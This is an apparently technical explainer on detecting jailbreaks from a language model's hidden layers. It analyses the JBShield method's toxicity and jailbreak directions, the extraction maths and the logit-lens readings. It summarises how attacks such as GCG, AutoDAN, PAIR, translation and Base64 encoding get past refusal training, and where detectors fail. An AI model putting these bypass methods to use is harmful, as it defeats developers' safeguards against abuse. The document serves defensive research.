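# Detecting Jailbreaks from a Language Model's Hidden Layers: Toxicity and Jailbreak Directions

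## Background: hidden states, refusals and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Many defences screen the text of the user's prompt or the model's reply for harmful content. Detection from hidden layers instead uses the numbers the model computes as it turns the prompt into a reply. Researchers record these numbers for harmful and harmless prompts and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. They then use the pattern to flag attacks, or alter the numbers while the model runs so that it refuses. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most complete accounts of the method. Companies now use related methods. OpenAI, for example, has added classifiers to the safeguards of its GPT-5.6 model that use these internal numbers to detect abuse in cybersecurity.

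### From a prompt to a vector

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer updates a token's vector by adding two terms to it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update as

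$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

where $h_t^{l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from that token and the tokens before it. The MLP term comes from a small neural network that transforms the information at one position. The vector $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state, or activation, and there is one for every token at every layer.

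*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that is small by current standards, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In that model, a prompt of twenty tokens produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers. Most of the detectors in this literature keep only the vector of the last token, at one layer or a few.

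Attention only runs backwards, so the first token's vector cannot contain anything about the rest of the sentence. As Kulumba and colleagues point out, only the last position has access to the whole input. The model also predicts its next word from there, so whatever matters for the reply has to reach that position. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the last token's hidden state as an embedding of the entire prompt, meaning a single vector that represents all of it.

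"The last token" can mean the last token of the user's instruction or the last token of the full input, because chat models wrap the instruction in formatting markers. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that hidden states at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the full input clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

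At the top of the stack the model has to get back from vectors to words. It does so with the output matrix, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Here $h_L$ is the final hidden state, LN rescales it, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. Multiplying by $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary held only "Sure" and "Sorry", with scores of 2 and 0, the model would assign 88% to "Sure" and 12% to "Sorry". The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The output matrix accepts any vector of the right length, so researchers can also apply it to vectors from the middle of the model to see which tokens get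 the highest scores. This technique is called the logit lens.

### Refusals, and how jailbreaks get round them

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests, so developers add that tendency afterwards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage method. In the first stage, developers give a reasoning model a prompt along with the written safety policy and record its reasoning and answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train a new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to follow the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such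 as o3, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

Yuan and colleagues call the result brittle, and they have a good example. They asked o3 for the technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered in full. When the user stated the purpose bluntly, o3 refused, although both prompts asked for the same information. For GPT-5 the company changed the score to

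$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is the helpfulness of the answer and $s$ its safety, each between 0 and 1. A very helpful but plainly unsafe answer earns $0.9 \times 0 = 0$, while a refusal that offers useful safe alternatives might earn $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. OpenAI calls this safe-completion training. One side effect is that "did the model refuse?" has a less clean answer for such models than for the older open models on which most research on hidden states relies.

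Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Research on hidden layers usually works more narrowly, contrasting harmful prompts with jailbreak prompts. A harmful prompt plainly requests something the model should refuse, and the model does refuse it. A jailbreak prompt contains the same request, reworded or wrapped in other text so that the model complies. Zhang and colleagues sort known attacks into five kinds: prompts that people write by hand, prompts that an algorithm optimises against the model, templates that an attacker fills with the request, indirect prompts that hide the intent behind innocent wording, and prompts that encode the request or translate it into a rare language.

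Wei and colleagues, in *Jailbroken* (2023), proposed two reasons why rewording a request can get past a model's refusals, and researchers still use both. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful as well as safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which following instructions conflicts with refusing. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a wide range of text but learns refusal from a much smaller set, so it can understand some inputs that its safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the second reason to compound attacks, with the hypothesis that techniques that fail individually can succeed together because the combination is further from the training examples.

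Refusal training has improved a good deal. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model could still be jailbroken, but that the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within half a year. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some other safeguard would have to catch the rest, roughly one request in twelve.

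The other safeguards vary widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

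### Concepts as directions

Detecting harm in a hidden state requires some idea of how the model stores a concept in 4,096 numbers. The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. As the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes it, a high-level concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a hidden state extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In the classic example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen". The two results are similar because both represent the difference in gender.

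*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple formal version, in which a hidden state is a sum of concept vectors:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

If that is even approximately right, we can isolate one of the terms by averaging the hidden states of many harmful prompts and subtracting the average for many benign ones. Whatever the two groups share cancels, leaving the vector for harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, describe this difference of means as the standard method. But if the harmful prompts are all commands and the benign ones are all questions, the "harm" vector will also include the difference between commands and questions.

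A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful prompts average $(4, 5)$ and the benign ones $(1, 1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the direction, scaled to length 1, is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Now a new prompt arrives with hidden state $h = (4, 3)$. Its projection on $v$ is

$$h \cdot v = 4 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.8 = 4.8$$

The harmful average projects to 6.4 and the benign average to 1.4, so a threshold halfway between them, at 3.9, would flag the new prompt. Dividing the prompt's projection by the length of $h$, which is 5, gives a cosine of 0.96. A hidden state of $(8, 6)$ would have twice the projection but the same cosine, because cosine measures only the angle. A hidden state of $(4, -3)$ has the same length as $h$ but is at a right angle to $v$, so its projection and cosine are both zero.

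In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3, which would indicate only weak alignment in two dimensions, can be a strong signal. But hidden states are not random, and Kulumba and colleagues caution that in late layers they tend to cluster around common directions, which inflates the cosines between them. A raw cosine therefore means little without the cosines of harmful and benign prompts at the same layer for comparison.

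*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. The difference matters in practice because stretching one axis of the space changes every cosine that involves that axis. A single word such as "refusal" can also correspond to more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of refusals and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for other refusals, such as refusals of tasks the model cannot perform. Detection depends on whether a direction from one set of prompts still separates harmful from benign prompts in another set, which has to be tested case by case.

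### Probes and how to score them

Researchers can also find a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input, while leaving the model unchanged. The most common kind, logistic regression, learns a vector $w$ and a number $b$ and outputs a probability that rises with $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state. So a linear probe also projects the hidden state onto a direction and applies a threshold. But training picks whichever direction best separates the training examples, whether or not it reflects the property researchers want to detect.

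Papers in this area often use the same few measures. Suppose a detector is given 100 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 benign ones, and it flags 90 of the jailbreaks and 20 of the benign prompts.

- The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the detector flags, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A typical false positive is a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program.
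- F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct (90 of 110, or 0.82), with recall, the share of jailbreaks caught (90 of 100, or 0.90). It is their harmonic mean, here 0.86.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three benign ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89.
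- Attack success rate measures the outcome for the attacker: if 12 of 50 attack prompts obtain a harmful answer, it is 24%.

All of these measures depend on choices that aren't visible in the reported score. The detector above would score an F1 of 0.94 instead of 0.86 if the test set held 100 benign prompts instead of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on equal numbers of jailbreak and benign prompts, which is common practice but very different from real traffic. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak, the detector above would raise more than 200 false alarms for every attack it caught. Attack success rates also depend on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. Zhang and colleagues used an automated judge for most attacks and checked the encoded and translated ones by hand.

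Every method that works on hidden states needs access to the model's internals. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can have it to a model with public weights, but a customer using a chat window sees only text. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence as one of JBShield's limitations. It is also why academic experiments mostly use open models of modest size, while evidence about the largest models comes from the companies that own them.

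Researchers with access to a model's hidden states have reported different results. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact. Chua and colleagues found successful attacks that suppressed the refusal signal, others that suppressed the harm signal, and one that suppressed both before the model had produced a word. This disagreement bears on two questions around which Zhang and colleagues built JBShield. The first is whether the model detects the harm in a jailbreak prompt, meaning that its hidden state still moves along the direction that separates harmful prompts from benign ones. The second is why the model complies if it does detect the harm.

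## Extracting the toxicity and jailbreak directions

Zhang and colleagues extract two vectors from a model to answer these two questions. The toxicity direction separates harmful prompts from benign ones, and the jailbreak direction separates jailbreak prompts from plainly worded harmful ones. JBShield calls them the "toxic concept" and the "jailbreak concept". The same short algorithm produces both vectors from different sets of prompts.

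### The algorithm

To find the toxicity direction at a given layer, the researchers take $N$ harmful and $N$ benign prompts and pair them at random. They run every prompt through the model and keep the hidden state of its last token, $e(x)$. In each pair they subtract the benign vector from the harmful one, and they stack the differences as the rows of a matrix:

$$D = \begin{bmatrix} e(x_1^{h}) - e(x_1^{b}) \\ \vdots \\ e(x_N^{h}) - e(x_N^{b}) \end{bmatrix}$$

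With 30 pairs and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, $D$ has 30 rows and 4,096 columns. The researchers then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of finding the main directions in a matrix, and keep only the first right singular vector. This is the vector $v$ of length 1 that lines up best with the rows, in the sense that it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i \cdot v)^2$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th row of $D$. For the jailbreak direction, the researchers subtract harmful vectors from jailbreak vectors and do the same again. They also run the algorithm on jailbreak and benign prompts, which gives a second toxicity direction that they can compare with the first.

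Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and every prompt sat exactly at its class average: benign prompts at $(1, 0)$, harmful ones at $(1, 2)$ and jailbreaks at $(3, 1.5)$. Every harmful-minus-benign difference is then $(0, 2)$, and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the toxicity direction $(0, 1)$. Every jailbreak-minus-harmful difference is $(2, -0.5)$, and dividing it by its length, about 2.06, gives a jailbreak direction of about $(0.97, -0.24)$. Its second number is negative because jailbreaks sit slightly lower on the toxicity axis than plain harmful prompts, at 1.5 instead of 2.

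The second toxicity direction is jailbreak minus benign, which is $(2, 1.5)$ and normalizes to $(0.8, 0.6)$. Its cosine is 0.60 with the first toxicity direction and 0.63 with the jailbreak direction. The average change from benign to jailbreak is the change from benign to harmful plus the change from harmful to jailbreak, so this "toxicity" direction also includes whatever the disguise adds to a prompt.

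### Which way the vector points

A singular vector has no fixed sign. The formula above squares each product, so $(0, -1)$ fits the data as well as $(0, 1)$. If the software returned $(0, -1)$, harmful prompts would score $-2$ and benign ones 0, and a detector that flags high scores would flag the benign prompts.

Fixing the sign takes a line or two of code. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects both classes onto the vector and flips the vector if the positive class has the lower average. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a majority rule over labelled examples that also fixes the sign. JBShield's pseudocode uses the first singular vector without checking its sign, and the paper gives no rule for choosing the sign. The sign matters when researchers read the direction as words or compare a new prompt with it,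 but not when they use the direction to change the model's answer. JBShield computes the size of that change from projections onto the same vector, so the two signs cancel.

### The prompts and the models

Zhang and colleagues took 850 benign prompts from Alpaca, a fine-tuning dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers. They took 850 harmful prompts from two collections of requests that a model should refuse, 520 from AdvBench and 330 from Hex-PHI. The jailbreak prompts came from nine attacks.

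| Attack | How it disguises the request | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| IJP ("in the wild") | Jailbreaks that users wrote and shared online | 850 |
| GCG | Adds a suffix that an algorithm optimises using the model's gradients | 850 |
| SAA | Combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search | 850 |
| AutoDAN | Wraps the request in a role-play text that a genetic algorithm refines | 850 |
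| PAIR | Has a second language model rewrite the request until it works | 850 |
| DrAttack | Splits the request into harmless-looking parts for the model to reassemble | 520 |
| Puzzler | Gives indirect clues to the request | 50 |
| Zulu | Translates the request into Zulu | 850 |
| Base64 | Encodes the request as a string of letters and digits | 850 |

That makes 6,520 prompts per model and 32,600 across the five models. Fewer of these are distinct, because Base64, for example, encodes a request the same way for every model.

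Zhang and colleagues extract a separate jailbreak direction for each attack. For each one, they randomly draw 30 benign, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts as a calibration set and keep the rest for testing. For Puzzler, this leaves only 20 jailbreak prompts for testing. They chose 30 after trying sizes from 10 to 50 on one model, Mistral-7B. With 10 prompts, the detector missed almost all PAIR jailbreaks, and with more than 30, its scores on some attacks fell. They based this choice on the same test results they report for Mistral-7B, which slightly inflates that model's scores. They also warn in the notes to their published code that results vary with the random choice of calibration prompts.

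The five models are Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. All have public weights, and they are now old and small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The newest dates from April 2024, before OpenAI introduced safe-completion training. Both Vicuna models are based on Llama 2, so agreement among the five is weaker evidence than agreement among five independently trained models would be.

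### What random pairing lets in

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two prompts in a pair would ideally differ only in whether they were harmful, but they pair prompts at random because real datasets seldom contain such close matches. A pair might therefore contain a request for malware and a request for a pasta recipe, and the difference between the two vectors reflects topic, length and phrasing as well as harm.

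Some of this averages out over many pairs. But a consistent difference between the datasets, such as commands in one and questions in the other, remains with any extraction method, and a detector could come to rely on it as a shortcut.

SVD adds a problem of its own. It doesn't average the differences between paired prompts, so its result can depend on how the prompts are paired. Take four prompts with the same class averages as before: benign ones at $(-0.5, 0)$ and $(2.5, 0)$, and harmful ones at $(-0.5, 2)$ and $(2.5, 2)$. Let the first number stand for topic, with cookery at $-0.5$ and computing at $2.5$. Pairing prompts on the same topic gives two differences of $(0, 2)$, and SVD returns $(0, 1)$, the correct answer. Pairing the same prompts across topics gives $(3, 2)$ and $(-3, 2)$. The sum of squares is then 18 along the topic axis and 8 along the toxicity axis, so SVD returns the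 topic axis, $(1, 0)$.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, gives the algebra behind this. The vector that SVD returns is the leading eigenvector of

$$\frac{1}{N} D^{\top} D = \operatorname{cov}(d) + \mu\mu^{\top}$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference and $\operatorname{cov}(d)$ describes how the individual differences scatter around it. If $\mu$ is long compared with the scatter, SVD returns very nearly the direction of $\mu$. If the scatter along some other direction is larger than the squared length of $\mu$, SVD can follow the scatter instead. Random pairing increases the scatter because topics no longer cancel within a pair. Real hidden states are more forgiving than the example, though, since topics vary along many of the 4,096 dimensions and no single one has to outweigh harm.

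For most of the attacks, the researchers generated the jailbreak prompts from harmful prompts in the same dataset, so they could have paired each jailbreak prompt with its original instead of pairing at random. Subtracting the original from the jailbreak version would have removed their shared topic.

Another weakness of the jailbreak direction is that the researchers kept the prompts each attack produced whether or not they worked. In a sample of 50 Zulu prompts, none succeeded against an undefended Vicuna-13B, and only five of 50 Base64 prompts did. The Zulu jailbreak direction in that model therefore cannot represent what makes the model comply. It more probably represents the difference between Zulu and English.

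### Other ways to find a direction

An alternative to SVD is to use the difference of class means, $\mu$, as the direction. In the four-prompt example, this gives $(0, 2)$ under either pairing, because pairing has no effect on an average. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) points out that this method doesn't need pairs, so the two groups can differ in size.

Henry compared the difference of means with SVD on 17 concepts in six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using matched pairs. On average, the difference of means did better by only 0.007 in AUROC at one layer and 0.005 at another. The gap was 0.003 where the two directions had a cosine of at least 0.99, but 0.139 in the 26 of 204 cases where the cosine fell below 0.90. Researchers can therefore check with little compute whether SVD has gone wrong, by computing both directions and seeing whether they agree.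 Random pairs should produce disagreement more often than Henry's matched ones.

A stronger-looking result against SVD applies less directly to JBShield because it comes from a test of principal component analysis (PCA), which normally subtracts the average before finding the main direction. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared ways of finding a vector to steer a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time with the difference of means, 80% with a classifier's direction and 64% with PCA of the pair differences. Subtracting the average removes $\mu$, and Im and Li note that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, nothing remains for PCA to find. JBShield's SVD skips the subtraction and would recover that vector perfectly.

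Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the best single vector to add if the aim is to move each negative example as close as possible, in squared distance, to its positive partner. A detector has a different aim, which is to tell the classes apart, and for that the scatter within each class matters too. Linear discriminant analysis takes it into account explicitly:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

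where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes the difference of means as the special case in which the scatter is equal in all directions. Otherwise the two can diverge sharply. The jailbreak difference in the first example was $(2, -0.5)$. If prompts within each class had a variance of 4 on the first axis and 0.25 on the second, the discriminant direction would be $(0.5, -2)$, or $(0.24, -0.97)$ at length 1. The difference of means points mainly along the first axis, and the discriminant mainly along the second, where the gap between classes is smaller but far less noisy.

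Logistic regression reaches a similar result by fitting the labels directly. In Henry's experiments it averaged an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.965 for the difference of means. Most of that gain came from the 22 of 102 combinations of model and concept where the difference of means scored below 0.95. Logistic regression improved those scores by 0.119 on average. These weak cases clustered in a few concepts, including threat severity and authorisation, for which the difference of means missed information present in the hidden states.

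A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. *Steering Awareness* (2025) lists taking the vector perpendicular to this boundary as a standard way to obtain a direction. The prompts nearest the boundary determine where it lies, so a few unusual or mislabelled ones can shift it.

In the first two-dimensional example, where every prompt is at its class average, all these methods except centred PCA and discriminant analysis give $(0, 1)$. Discriminant analysis can't be used there because the classes have no internal scatter. The methods give different directions when the data are noisy, and the classifiers can also overfit when data are scarce. With 60 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore not evidence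 that the classifier has found harm.

Scarce data also make the difference of means less reliable. Henry estimated how closely directions from two separate samples of $n$ pairs agree, and fitted the curve

$$\cos(n) = \frac{1}{1 + c/n}$$

where $c$ was typically about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for Gemma-2-2B. At 30 pairs, the curve gives a cosine of 0.90 for GPT-2 and only 0.38 for Gemma. These figures are for other concepts in other models, and harm may well be easier to find, but they are a good reason to repeat the extraction with several calibration sets before trusting a direction from one.

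Zhao and colleagues told harm and refusal signals apart, but no method can separate two properties that always occur together in the data. If the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the benign ones, the difference between the two groups contains both signals. A "toxicity direction" extracted from such data may be partly a refusal direction, and jailbreaks are designed to change the refusal part.

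### Choosing a layer

The algorithm gives a direction at every layer, and JBShield uses only one layer for each direction. To choose the layer for toxicity, Zhang and colleagues compute the average cosine between paired harmful and benign prompts,

$$S^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(e^{l}(x_i^{h}),\, e^{l}(x_i^{b})\big)$$

and take the layer $l$ where it is lowest. The idea is that the model separates the two classes most clearly where their vectors point in the most different directions. They choose the jailbreak layer in the same way from jailbreak and harmful prompts, so the two directions can come from different layers. In the first two-dimensional example, the cosine is 0.45 between harmful and benign prompts and 0.80 between jailbreak and harmful ones.

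JBShield's criterion doesn't compare the average cosine between harmful and benign prompts with a baseline, such as the average cosine between two benign prompts. Suppose both averages are 0.50 at one layer. That layer spreads all prompts apart, whether or not they are harmful. At another layer, the harmful–benign average might be 0.70 and the benign–benign average 0.90, which is a real difference. JBShield would still choose the first layer because its harmful–benign average is lower. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) includes the missing comparison. It plots benign–benign and benign–malicious cosines at each layer and looks for the layers where the two curves diverge.

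Cosine also depends on where the vectors sit relative to the origin. If we add 10 to the first number of every vector in the example, the benign and harmful prompts move to $(11, 0)$ and $(11, 2)$. The difference between them is still $(0, 2)$ and they are just as easy to separate, but their cosine rises from 0.45 to 0.98.

Real models have offsets like this. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five dimensions dominated the cosine in the later layers of four early language models. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine between random words. When they set individual dimensions to zero, those that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) links this to more recent findings in large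 language models, where single dimensions can reach values in the thousands. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension before computing cosines, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

Henry avoids both problems by dividing the distance between the class means by the typical scatter within a class. For the four prompts above, this score is $2/1.5$, or 1.33, and adding 10 to every first number doesn't change it.

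It is less clear how much the choice of layer matters. Across 29 models, Henry found that a concept's direction changes a good deal over the group of layers in which it forms, with an average cosine of only 0.285 between its direction at the start and at the end. A direction from one layer may therefore be of little use at another. But when he extracted the direction afresh at each layer, moving from the layer of greatest separation to one just past the end of that group made no measurable difference to AUROC, so an imperfect choice among layers where the classes separate well may have little effect on detection. JBShield's criterion could still pick a layer where the classes barely separate, and the cosine alone would not show this.

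## Reading directions as words with the logit lens

A direction is a list of several thousand numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether it separates harm from harmlessness or commands from questions. The logit lens is a quick way to check. It lists the tokens that the model's output matrix scores highest for that direction. Zhang and colleagues read JBShield's directions this way, and they rely heavily on the resulting words to argue that the directions represent harm and compliance.

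### From hidden states to words

The technique dates from 2020, when a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, recount, the predictions at successive layers converged fairly steadily on the model's final answer. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the hidden state, the model's final scores are

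$$W_U\,\text{LN}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k>l} F_k\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{LN}(h_l)$$

The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $l$. For the last token of a prompt, this prediction is a guess at the first word of the reply.

The logit lens needs a different interpretation when it is applied to the difference between two hidden states, because the model never computes that difference as a state of its own. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, "The", "Sorry" and "Sure". Ignoring normalisation, let their scores be 6, 3 and 1 for the average harmful prompt and 6, 0 and 2 for the average benign one. "The" ranks first in both cases. Because multiplying by a matrix is linear, the scores for the difference vector are the harmful scores minus the benign ones, which are 0, 3 and −1. "Sorry" now ranks first because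 its score rises most from benign to harmful prompts, although the model would probably not have said it in either case.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give the formula behind this interpretation. If $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix for token $t$, adding $m$ times a vector $v$ to the hidden state gives

$$p(t \mid h + mv) \propto \exp(w_t \cdot h)\,\exp(m\,w_t \cdot v)$$

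In the example, adding the difference vector once makes "Sorry" about 20 times more likely relative to "The", since $e^3 \approx 20$.

### Normalisation and early layers

JBShield's formula is $W_U v$, without the final normalisation. In models such as Mistral-7B, that step rescales the hidden state to a standard size and multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. Skipping the rescaling doesn't affect the ranking of tokens for a single vector, because every score changes by the same proportion, but skipping the learned factors can. For example, if $v = (1, 0.8)$ and two tokens have rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in $W_U$, the first token scores 1 and the second scores 0.8. With learned factors of 0.5 and 1, the first scores 0.5 and the second still scores 0.8, so their order reverses.

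The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, because the later layers still have a lot to add and may store information differently. In one example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read. They also found that the lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small model and one about 75 times larger.

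Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the offset $b_l$ until the predictions match the final layer's as closely as possible. The offset cancels for a difference vector, since $(A_l h_1 + b_l) - (A_l h_2 + b_l) = A_l(h_1 - h_2)$. Reading a direction with the logit lens therefore avoids the error from a constant shift, but not the error from changes in how layers store information. JBShield's main example comes from layer 24 of 32, where those changes should matter less than in early layers.

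### The words in JBShield's directions

Zhang and colleagues list four tokens for each direction in Mistral-7B. The toxicity direction listed for each attack is the one found by comparing that attack's jailbreak prompts with benign prompts.

| Prompts | Toxicity direction | Jailbreak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethical | – |
| IJP | understood, received, Received, hell | understood, Hello, received, interpreted |
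| GCG | caution, warning, disclaimer, warn | CHANT, Subject, plaat, bekan |
| SAA | sure, Sure, sorry, assured | sure, Sure, mystery, CHANT |
| AutoDAN | character, persona, caution, disclaimer | character, protagon, persona, imagined |
| PAIR | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethica | yes, sure, Sure, Subject |
| DrAttack | caution, sorry, unfortunately, Sorry | sure, Sure, response, Response |
| Puzzler | bekan, implement, pdata, erste | bekan, occas, CHANT, plaat |
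| Zulu | translate, sorry, transl, Translation | CHANT, translate, IMIT, translated |
| Base64 | decode, base, received, unfortunately | decode, interpretation, received, reception |

In the clearest examples, the toxicity directions for plain harmful prompts decode to warnings, as do those for GCG and PAIR prompts, even though both attacks disguise the request. The jailbreak directions for SAA, PAIR and DrAttack decode to "sure", which fits attacks designed to make the model agree. AutoDAN's jailbreak direction decodes to "character" and "persona", consistent with its use of role-play.

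Other rows fit less well. Of the nine attacks, four have a toxicity direction that gives "caution", and three more give an apology such as "sorry" but not "caution". IJP and Puzzler give neither. The "hell" in the IJP row is more likely the start of "hello" than a sign of harm. SAA's toxicity direction gives "sure" ahead of "sorry", which is less surprising because that direction also includes the effect of the disguise. GCG is harder to explain, because Zhang and colleagues list it among the attacks whose jailbreak directions reflect compliance, but its row for Mistral-7B contains only fragments and "Subject". In Vicuna-7B, the same attack does give "sure".

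The token "CHANT" appears in the jailbreak directions of four attacks that have little in common. It may be one of the tokens that the logit lens ranks highly regardless of the input.

Zhang and colleagues also removed unreadable characters and kept only interpretable words, so the four printed words are not necessarily the highest-scoring tokens. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so a few suggestive words could rank near the top by chance. A useful control would be to extract directions from random groups of benign prompts, filter their tokens in the same way, and test whether someone who didn't know which direction was which could match the words to the attacks.

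Results from the other four models suggest that the toxicity direction could also be read as the opening of a refusal. Plain harmful prompts give "Sorry", "cannot" and "I" in Llama2-7B, and "I", "Illegal" and "legality" in Llama3-8B. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first word of its reply to a harmful request. For harmless requests, the most likely first word is "Here", at 0.26, which is also among the words in Llama3-8B's jailbreak direction for AutoDAN.

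The logit lens turns a hidden state into a guess about the reply, so when a direction contains both harm and refusal, the lens will tend to show the refusal. The word "sorry" shows that harmful prompts move the model towards apologising, but not that the model represents harm separately from refusal.

### What readable words can prove

Similar work on GPT-2 shows how much further evidence it takes to get from words to a mechanism. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on a dataset of 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe was 94% accurate on comments held out from training, and its top tokens were obscenities. They then looked for matching vectors among the model's own weights. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

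$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

and the input determines only the weights $m_i$. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 such vectors in each of its 24 layers. Among those closest to the probe's direction, some gave swear words and one gave "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

Lee and colleagues next tested whether these vectors affected what the model wrote. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer cut the average toxicity score of its text from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single MLP vector cut it to 0.305. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. They also trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse continuations. After this training, the toxic vectors had hardly changed, but the model gave them less weight.

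Lee later co-wrote *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which found this account incomplete. In four models, Yang, Sondej and colleagues gave selected neurons the activity they would have after DPO and left the rest alone. Each neuron controls the weight on one MLP vector. The neurons whose vectors gave toxic words under the logit lens accounted for 20% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the three newer models. Most of the effect came from small changes spread across the other neurons.

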